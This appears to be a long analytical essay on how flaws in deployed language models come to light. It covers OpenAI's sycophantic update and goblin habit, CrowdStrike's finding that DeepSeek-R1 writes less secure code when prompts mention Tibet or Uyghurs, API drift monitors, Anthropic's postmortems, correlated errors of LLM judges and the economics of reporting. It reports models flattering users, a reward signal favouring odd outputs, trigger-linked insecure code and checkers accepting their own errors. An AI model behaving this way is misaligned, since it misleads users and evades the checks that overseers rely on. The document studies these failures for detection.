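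OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

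The small trial failed because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI had also used such ratings as a new reward in training this version, which probably contributed to the flattery. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have produced the same favourable result with more confidence. Pooling many people's reactions can reveal a flaw that no single reaction shows, but only if the flaw makes the reactions worse, and this one made them better.

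After the release, OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback. It hasn't said how much each contributed to Sunday's decision, though it did thank the people who had spoken up, so the episode doesn't show that users alone would have been enough. OpenAI could also easily trace the change in behaviour to the new model because it had just made the switch. Hundreds of millions of people moved to the new version within two days, so anyone who found ChatGPT strangely flattering that weekend could find others who agreed. Deployers switch between snapshots in different months, so even if each of them notices a change, they will not all be discussing it at once.

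### Goblins

A much slower case came later the same year. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though it thinks the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

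Mentions of creatures such as goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and both OpenAI and its users noticed. This time the company compared answers under the different personality settings that ChatGPT users could choose. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response under the other settings. OpenAI then found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the part of its training meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, probably because later training reused some of the model's own outputs.

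OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the root cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that people outside the company spotted this instruction in late April. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

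OpenAI first measured the flaw within weeks of the launch, and a public explanation followed roughly five months later. OpenAI had the model's answers on file and could search them for a word. Complaints about the model's manner had prompted the check, but OpenAI ran the search only because a researcher had come across the creatures a few times and thought they were worth counting.

### Why one took a weekend and the other months

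The size of the change is part of the explanation. OpenAI hasn't published how often goblins appeared, but suppose, as an invented figure, that one answer in 10,000 contained the word before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% would make it 2.75 in 10,000. By the sample-size formula for statistical flaws, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power, detecting this would take about 89,000 answers, which is twelve years of reading at 20 answers a day. OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, could detect the rise with a text search. The flattery showed in the model's ordinary conversation, and people could meet it several times a day.

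The two flaws also differed in how easy they were to spot from a single answer. Someone who sees ChatGPT praise an obviously terrible plan knows that something is wrong, and can post a screenshot that convinces other people. By contrast, OpenAI says that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. In the terms of the arithmetic, the flattery was close to a conspicuous flaw and the goblins were a statistical one. The flattery doesn't fit perfectly, because people in the A/B test were presumably flattered too, yet they liked the model. Flattery may be easier to recognise in an answer to somebody else.

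The potential for harm also mattered. OpenAI worried that the flattering model could affect people's mental health, make them emotionally dependent on it or encourage risky behaviour, so it acted on a Sunday night. The goblins were harmless, so OpenAI had little reason to keep looking after November, and much of the delay came from its priorities. If wrong drug doses had risen by the same 175%, the company would surely have looked for a cause straight away, provided that someone had thought to count them.

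All three explanations predict an effect in the same direction, so two episodes cannot show which matters most. The most informative case would be a flaw that does serious harm but is hard to see in a single answer, and neither episode involved such a flaw.

The people who saw both flaws were also largely direct users of OpenAI's own products. In ChatGPT and Codex there was no deployer's product between the model and the user, and OpenAI had the records, knew each user's personality setting and could change the model itself. If the Nerdy instructions had belonged to another company's homework app, its staff would have seen many goblins and blamed their own instructions, which did ask for playful language, but that explanation would have been only partly correct. A bank with sober instructions would have seen hardly any goblins and thought nothing of them. OpenAI found the cause by comparing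 the two kinds of use, which neither the app company nor the bank could have done alone.

### Insecure code for users in Tibet

Some flaws appear only when the input contains something that few users write. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with downloadable weights that is good at writing code. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affected the security of that code, and published its method and results in November as *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

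The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the standing instructions given to the model. All but one version told the model to write code for a particular kind of organisation or place, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination of task and instructions five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model they tested. A second AI model rated the security of every answer from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, a person scored 85 of the answers, and the AI rater was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

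DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions contained none of the added words, and in 27.2% when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each variation had 250 answers, so the Tibet variation produced 68 vulnerable answers, compared with an expected 47 or 48. With 121 variations, a few would look bad by chance, so this result alone would be only moderate evidence. It is more convincing that the words that made the code significantly worse had something in common. They included Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a religious movement that China bans), and none of them had anything to do with the coding tasks.

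CrowdStrike suggests, without claiming to know the cause, that training to satisfy China's rules on political content may have taught the model to associate these names with something negative, which affected its work in general. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

Few of R1's deployers could have noticed the insecure code, because it could look fine. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, but anyone working for that group would have discovered this within a few attempts. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community, and it built a complete app with a sign-up form, a user database and an administration panel. The app worked, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administration panel. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website,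 the results had some flaws, but none as severe.

By the same formula as before, a developer in Tibet who uses R1 every day would need an expert to check about 470 of its programs to detect a rise from 19% to 27.2%. That assumes she knows that 19% is normal, which is unlikely. If her standing instructions always mention Tibet, she has only ever seen the higher rate. Developers elsewhere get the normal rate but have no reason to mention Tibet, so neither group sees both rates.

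A company that sells a coding assistant built on R1 might have both kinds of customer. It could find the flaw if it rated the security of the code and compared customers by region or religion, but it has no obvious reason to. If only one request in a thousand contained a sensitive word, the overall rate of insecure code would hardly change. DeepSeek was not in a much better position, since it has no record of what R1 writes on other people's computers.

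News of the flaw came out about eight months after R1's release. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's list of AI incidents, is dated 17 September. CrowdStrike describes its own tests and mentions no complaint from a deployer. Its researchers sent the same task many times and changed only a few words, which R1's ordinary users had no reason to do. For a flaw like this, one team with 30,250 prompts was more useful than any number of deployers doing their normal work.

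CrowdStrike's researchers also knew where to look. They say that political biases were to some extent easy to anticipate, and Chinese models' reluctance to discuss political topics was already well known. They think other models may have their own trigger words. If those words have no political meaning, testers will have no similar clue about which ones to try.

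## Telling a fault in the model from a fault in one's own product

A deployer whose product misbehaves has a harder time finding the cause than CrowdStrike's researchers, who varied only a few words at a time. Her prompt, her data, her code and the model can all produce the same wrong answer, and she has sensible reasons to check her own work first.

### Why suspicion falls on the deployer's own work

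A deployer usually changes her own product far more often than the model changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly test requests to 189 endpoints, each an address at which one company serves one model, for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. A deployer who edits her prompt once a week makes 52 changes a year. If she knows only that something went wrong after a change, the odds are about 60 to 1 that the change was hers. The true odds are lower because the researchers flagged only large shifts, but they would have to have missed about 98% of the changes for the provider to be as likely as the deployer to have made the change.

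Her own parts are also the easiest to test. She can restore last week's prompt in a minute, but she can't look inside the model. Her only quick test of the model is to send the failed request again, and the result can mislead her. Suppose the snapshot that drops "not" from one lease summary in two thousand does so at random. The clerk would have to run the lease about 1,400 times for an even chance of seeing the error again. A correct summary on the second attempt is therefore almost no evidence that the model works, but she could easily mistake it for proof.

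When a product goes wrong, an engineer usually looks for what changed on the day the trouble began. If the flaw was in her pinned model snapshot from the start, there is no such day. Pinning protects her from silent changes to the model, but it also removes the clue that a change would have given her. She may learn of the flaw only when she moves to a newer snapshot and some of her errors disappear. By then she has probably rewritten her prompt for the new model, and she may credit the rewrite for the improvement.

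### Customers who have not upgraded yet

Staggered upgrades make it harder for deployers to notice a change together, but help them tell whether a fault comes from the model or from their own product, because the customers still on the old snapshot act as a comparison group.

Suppose that 1,000 deployers read invoices with the same provider's model, and half of them move to a new snapshot in March. Over the next month, the movers' error rate rises from 2% to 3.5%, while the others' rises from 2% to 2.5%. Something that affected everyone, perhaps a new tax form, probably accounts for half a point of the movers' increase, which leaves one point associated with the new snapshot. Statisticians call this method difference in differences, and it works here because 500 companies are unlikely to break their own code in the same month. Telling 2% from 3% without a known base rate takes about 9,300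 reviewed outputs in each group, which 500 deployers reviewing 200 outputs a day each would collect in a little over two hours. If the other 500 switch in June and their errors also rise by a point that month, the case that the snapshot is at fault is much stronger.

Comparing companies that have switched to a new snapshot with those still on the old one can mislead. Companies that upgrade early may differ from those that wait, and companies often rewrite their prompts in the same week they switch, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes. If a flaw exists in both snapshots, it raises both groups' errors equally, so the difference between them doesn't reveal it. The comparison also becomes impossible once the provider retires the old snapshot. Most of the application owners in Kim's study of retired models switched only after the shutdown, when they could no longer run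 the two versions side by side.

While both snapshots are available, a deployer can compare them without anyone else's data by sending the same documents to each with the same prompt. For something like an invoice total, she only needs to read the cases where the two disagree. Few deployers will do this without a reason to suspect the model, since it doubles the cost of the requests.

### Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

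A deployer can also test the model directly, without waiting for her product to fail. She sends a fixed set of prompts to the API, keeps the answers as a baseline, and later sends the same prompts again. Because a model often words its answer differently each time, she has to test statistically whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than chance.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that checks every few hours whether a model's answers have changed. It makes 800 short requests, turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its text, and measures the distance between the old and new collections. To estimate how large a distance chance would produce, it repeatedly splits the combined old and new answers at random into two groups and measures the distance between them. If hardly any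 random split gives a distance as large as the real one, the answers have probably changed. The monitor accumulates evidence across checks, so a small lasting shift can eventually trigger an alarm.

The researchers tested the hourly checks on models they had altered. The next check detected a switch to another model family, a newer version, different serving software or lower numerical precision. Detecting a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

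Other tests are much cheaper because they need only one word of output. Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave its leading candidates for each word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" and averaged these probabilities over repeated requests. In experiments on small models, this detected a single step of further training on one example. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

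Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a way to detect changes in a model from the first word of its answers. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always give the same first word, even after a slight change to the model. But on a few prompts two words are almost exactly tied, so the first word varies between them, and nearly any change to the model breaks the tie. The researchers found such prompts and sent each of 53 endpoints up to 15 requests a day. In 23 days they detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI that it had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

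An alarm from any of these tests means only that the answers have changed. They may be no worse, and the cause may be the weights, the serving software or the hardware. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged the hosting company Parasail, its staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four other providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

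When several companies host the same model, a tester can narrow down the cause of a fault by comparing the hosts. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the host DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, stayed stable. That pattern suggests the fault was in DeepInfra's setup rather than the weights. Leshin and colleagues also score each host by its distance from all the others, but these scores barely change if all the hosts shift in the same way at once.

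These tests compare a model with its own past, so they can't reveal a flaw that was already in the snapshot when the tester recorded her baseline. If a deployer deliberately switches snapshots, the tests will almost certainly detect a change because the model is different, but that doesn't tell her whether the new model has a flaw.

Some tests instead compare the API with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. This works only if the tester can get the weights, and it would miss a flaw in the weights because the tester's copy would have it too.

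*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The method also needs the advertised model's weights. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests and short answers, two older tests never caught a provider that diverted 10% of its traffic. The new method caught the main substitute models between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers. When the provider diverted 5%, it caught them between 9% and 95% of the time.

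### Claude in August and September 2025

Faults that reach only some requests can be hard even for the provider to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three in the systems that run Claude. On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, ones configured for an upcoming feature that handles much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

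The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August and affected neither Bedrock nor Vertex AI. A misconfiguration occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. A change to the software that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. As a result, the software sometimes failed to consider the most likely word.

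Some users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had difficulty telling these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent. It fixed the stray characters on 2 September and began releasing the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began. The routing fix reached all of Bedrock only on 18 September. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults on 9 September and added another affected model three days later.

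Anthropic has not published how often misrouted requests failed. If we use invented rates of 10% for normal requests and 20% for misrouted ones, the sample-size formula for statistical flaws gives the number of requests someone would have to review, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Requests to review |
|---|---|---|---|
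| From 5 August | 0.8% | 10.08% | 2.7 million |
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 11.6% | 7,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 10.018% | 53 million |

A deployer who reviewed 200 requests a day would have needed 37 years to detect the fault at its early level. A thousand such deployers pooling their reviews would have needed about two weeks, so they could have found it around 19 August, before Anthropic began to investigate. On Bedrock, the same thousand would have needed about nine months, but the fault lasted little more than one. At the worst hour's rate, 7,000 requests would have been enough, but they would all have had to come from that hour.

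The fault was much easier for some users to see, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Someone whose requests each had a 20% chance of failing would need to review only about 210 to detect the rise in failures. Other customers had no misrouted requests and could truthfully report that Claude was working normally. Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

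Small daily tests for changes would probably have missed the early stage. With 0.8% of requests misrouted at random, a tester who sent 15 requests a day would have had an 11% daily chance of reaching a wrong server, and one odd answer in 15 looks like noise. A deployer who used Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic's API and Bedrock would have had a better clue in late August, because the Thai characters appeared on only one of the two. Her prompt and the model's weights were the same on both, so she could have ruled them out as the cause.

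Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow diagnosis. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not indicate a single cause. Engineers knew that complaints online had increased, but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's otherwise standard traffic change.

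The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour depended on details such as whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

The stray characters lasted eight days and the routing fault lasted thirty, which is consistent with faults being found sooner when a single instance is enough to recognise them. This is weak evidence because the investigation was already under way when Anthropic fixed the first of them.

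### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which appeared on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the company's own products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium so that users would wait less. It reversed this on 7 April.
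- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning disappeared on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

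Deployers who called the models directly through the API were not exposed to these changes. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents, so they could reach products built with it. Inside Claude Code, each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic again had trouble telling the early complaints from ordinary variation. Not all of its staff were using the public version of the tool, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. The bug had also passed several code reviews by people and automated tools.

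While Anthropic was still investigating, a customer published a far more detailed analysis than most deployers would attempt. According to the blog Rentier Digital, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the report on GitHub on 2 April. It covers 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). According to a copy posted by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude produced the analysis from the logs of a user called Ben, so the sessions may not have been Laurenzo's own.

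The logs show that the model read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 over the next two weeks. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

Laurenzo attributed the decline to the model reasoning less. The central finding in TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* is that the decline correlated with a new setting that hid the model's reasoning. The setting first appeared in the logs on 5 March. By 8 March, when someone else reported a drop in quality, it hid more than half of the reasoning.

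Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the setting only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. He pointed to two other changes, the lower default effort and the switch on 9 February to letting the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 decide for itself how long to think.

The report's figures support Cherny on the hidden reasoning. The analysis estimated the length of each reasoning block from a signature in the logs that closely tracked its length. The typical block's estimated length had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the setting appeared. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after all the reasoning was hidden.

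Laurenzo's broader claim, that the model was reasoning less, fits Anthropic's account better. The lower default effort reduced thinking, and the bug in idle sessions discarded earlier reasoning. But the logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of that bug and none of the period after the 16 April instruction. The sharpest fall in reading came in mid-February, before any of Anthropic's three changes, and the 9 February change fits that date better.

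That change isn't among the three that Anthropic listed, so its list may be incomplete. In another comment, bcherny reported on five transcripts from a user whose effort was already set to high. He said the turns where Claude made things up contained no reasoning, and he suspected that the model was reasoning too little on some turns.

The customer's own behaviour had also changed. Ben ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The logs alone can't fully separate the effect of this increase from the effect of Anthropic's changes. A controlled comparison of the same tasks at medium and high effort might have separated them, which users could have run because they controlled the setting, but they had to know that the default had changed. Claude Code had displayed a notice, yet one user in the Hacker News thread lost about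 a day's work before realising this.

Both episodes were caused by faults in serving or in the product around the model, not in the weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post named after Anthropic's own, that the complaints were well founded but the models had not caused the problems.

Neither case, then, shows how long people would take to trace a flaw in the weights. Such a flaw would be easier to study in one respect, because it would not come and go depending on which server handled a request. It would be harder to study in others, because a flaw present since a snapshot's release would match no later entry in the provider's record of changes, and customers who reached the model by another route would have it too. Early reports would still be difficult to tell from ordinary complaints, and a customer with excellent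 records could still describe the symptoms correctly but get part of the cause wrong.

### When the checker has the same blind spot

People who use Claude Code interactively can often see when it does something foolish. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* quotes a user's warning that in automated pipelines, quality drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream." A deployer who can't pay people to read every output often uses a language model to check the outputs. A model can check every invoice instead of 200 a day, which would help greatly with statistical flaws if it made different mistakes from the model it was checking.

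Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

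Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine models that labelled about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

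k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adds that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and what the paper calls decision models tended to make the same errors, even though they are different kinds of model.

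However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking the work of AI agents overlapped on average by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is encouraging for a deployer whose checker comes from a different developer. But if overlap means the share of two checkers' combined mistakes that both made, independent checkers that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

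Having a model check its own work may be the worst choice. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

The researchers then gave each of the six models the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. Each model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's errors were. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Larger models may do better, and errors may differ between tasks such as reading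 an X-ray and reading a lease.

Even so, suppose the checker in the invoice example misses 71% of errors and never objects to a correct total. A rise in the true error rate from 2% to 3% then appears as a rise from 0.58% to 0.87%. By the usual formula, the deployer needs about 15,000 checked invoices, instead of 4,200, to detect the rise, which is manageable if the checking is automatic.

The main danger is that the checker misses the new errors more often than the old ones. If the flaw comes from something the two models share, such as training data, the checker may accept all of the extra errors, and the measured rate then stays at 0.58% however many invoices it checks. Pooling won't help if the other deployers' checkers miss the same errors. A clerk who compares 4,200 totals with the original invoices would probably find the rise in errors that a million automatic checks would miss.

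## Reporting what was seen, and combining the reports

A clerk may find a missing "not" or a rise in wrong totals without telling anyone outside her firm. Nobody can combine her observation with those from other firms if it stays in her company's files, and most of the pressures on her favour leaving it there.

### Why a deployer may keep quiet

Suppose the clerk at the property firm suspects the model. She has probably solved her own problem already, by adding an instruction to keep all negatives or by asking a colleague to check the subletting clauses. A report would take her an hour or two and would not help her this week. She would need to know which snapshot the firm uses, and perhaps only the company that supplied its software can tell her. If she writes in, the likely reply is that she should check her prompt.

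Her best evidence is the lease and its faulty summary, but the lease belongs to a client, and the firm's contract may forbid her to share it. She could remove the names and the address, but the provider would then have a document the model has never summarised, and having the model summarise it a few times would prove nothing about the original error.

Embarrassment can also discourage a firm from reporting a flaw. A report puts in writing that the firm sent out wrong summaries, and clients, insurers or a court might read it later. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed how nine safety-critical industries in the United States report accidents and near misses. They point out that a voluntary system meant for learning fails if the people it relies on expect fines for what they report. Nobody would fine a property firm for telling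 an AI company about a bad summary, but a firm that has misinformed tenants could face claims, so it has reason to be similarly cautious.

All of this would hold even if the firm were the model's only customer. When there are thousands of other customers, the clerk can also tell herself that one of them will surely report it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled that idea as a game. Suppose N deployers all know of a flaw, and one report is enough to get it fixed. A deployer that reports loses c. If nobody reports, each deployer loses b, which is larger than c. Each deployer wants the flaw reported but would rather someone else did it, and they all decide at the same time without consulting each other.

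Let q be the chance that any one deployer stays silent. A silent deployer loses b only if the other N − 1 are silent as well, so her expected loss is b × q^(N−1). If she reports, she loses c for certain. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing her behaviour alone, the two losses are equal, because otherwise everyone would prefer the same option. That gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or

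P(nobody reports) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If reporting costs a tenth of what the flaw costs each deployer, the game gives these results:

| Deployers who know of the flaw | Chance that each reports | Average number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | just under 10% |

The chance that nobody reports the flaw rises from 1% with two deployers to nearly 10% with a thousand, then levels off at c/b. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the same game to animals that see a predator and must decide whether to give a risky alarm call. When the harm from calling is 0.3 times the harm from an attack, no animal calls in 9% of cases with two animals, 26% with ten and 29% with fifty.

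A 10% chance that nobody reports the flaw is bad but not disastrous. The average number of reports is more worrying for pooling, since a thousand witnesses send about as many reports as ten do. In the earlier example, a provider whose model was working normally received 50 complaints a month, so two more would not stand out.

The game also shows how a workaround can prevent a report. Once the clerk has patched her own prompt, the flaw harms her much less, so b falls while c stays the same. If b falls below c, she does not report even when she knows that nobody else will. The number of other deployers then makes no difference, and a flaw that is easy to work around could last a long time while every affected customer is content.

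### What people did when researchers tried it

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that in laboratory experiments, each person volunteers less often in a larger group, as the theory predicts, but researchers have typically not found the predicted rise in the chance that nobody volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew.

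The largest groups are in *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), in which 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia each chose once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone in the group volunteered, everyone received 10 euros, and each volunteer paid 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others. By the formula, about half of the groups of 15 should have failed at the lower cost and nearly four fifths at the higher. All twelve had a volunteer, and so did every larger group. In the group of 103, where the theory predicts that fewer than 1% would volunteer, 21% did. There were only four groups of 39 or more, so the evidence that very large groups succeed is thin, although the individual choices of the 273 people in them also suggest that they do. The groups of three did worst, with a volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

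Kopányi-Peuker also explains why the famous bystander experiments cannot settle the matter. In the 1968 study, in which someone appeared to have a seizure, each group contained one real subject and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. The study showed that a person is less likely to report when others are present, but not whether a group of real people would have left the emergency unreported.

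Some people like to be the one who acts. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) opens with a driver who passes debris on a busy road and wonders whether another commuter has already reported it. In the experiment, everyone in a group except one member received a $10 bonus, and a volunteer could share the loss by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered as soon as they could, although waiting would have let someone else pay. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced the helpers' names. Between 17% and 42% would not help even when nobody else could.

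Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that people who want to act are enough to overcome free-riding, "unless widespread participation is needed." One keen deployer with a screenshot may be enough to expose a conspicuous flaw. But finding a statistical flaw requires combining reports from many deployers, and if only enthusiasts report, the reports will be few and come from an unusual set of deployers.

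Delay is a problem even when somebody eventually volunteers. In an experiment that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes in which any one member could make an investment that benefited all three. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in two thirds of those the investment came at the last moment. Deployers have no deadline that would push them to report a flaw.

Students who can volunteer with a click are a poor guide to how companies with lawyers behave. The game also assumes that each player knows the flaw is shared, which a deployer usually hasn't established. A deployer who blames her own prompt isn't counting on others to report the flaw, because she doesn't think it affects them. When customers did believe that Claude had got worse, in the summer of 2025 and again the next spring, they complained in large numbers. Free-riding is therefore probably a smaller cause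 of silence than uncertainty about the source of the problem, the ease of a workaround, and the difficulty of writing a useful report.

### What makes a report usable

A provider learns very little from a report of one wrong answer. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) contrast language and image models, which people expect to make mistakes, with ordinary software, where a security hole either exists or doesn't. If a user reports that a spam filter let one email through, the provider may at most add that email to the training data. Cattell and colleagues argue that people have to collect errors into an unbiased set and judge them together before calling them a flaw, except for a few failures so bad that one is enough.

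A reporter is in a weak position because she rarely has an unbiased sample, while the provider has the overall figures. Cattell and colleagues warn that a provider might reject a valid report by saying that the model is performing within its normal limits, which no outsider can verify. They propose an independent panel to settle these disputes. Organisers tried the idea at the 2024 DEF CON security conference. Participants received a document stating what a model was for and submitted reports with statistical support, and a panel ruled on disagreements. The process worked as a competition, but getting busy deployers to do the statistics is harder.

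Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems before developing FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws to many organisations at once. AI developers run four of the systems, and the others belong to security agencies, public databases and similar bodies. Three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when competing models could have the same weakness.

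The forms differ greatly in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, four of them required, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems, has 53. Short forms get more responses and long ones give the recipient more information, but the main problem is what the forms leave out. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Most of the systems have a field for the model's name but no standard fields for the rest.

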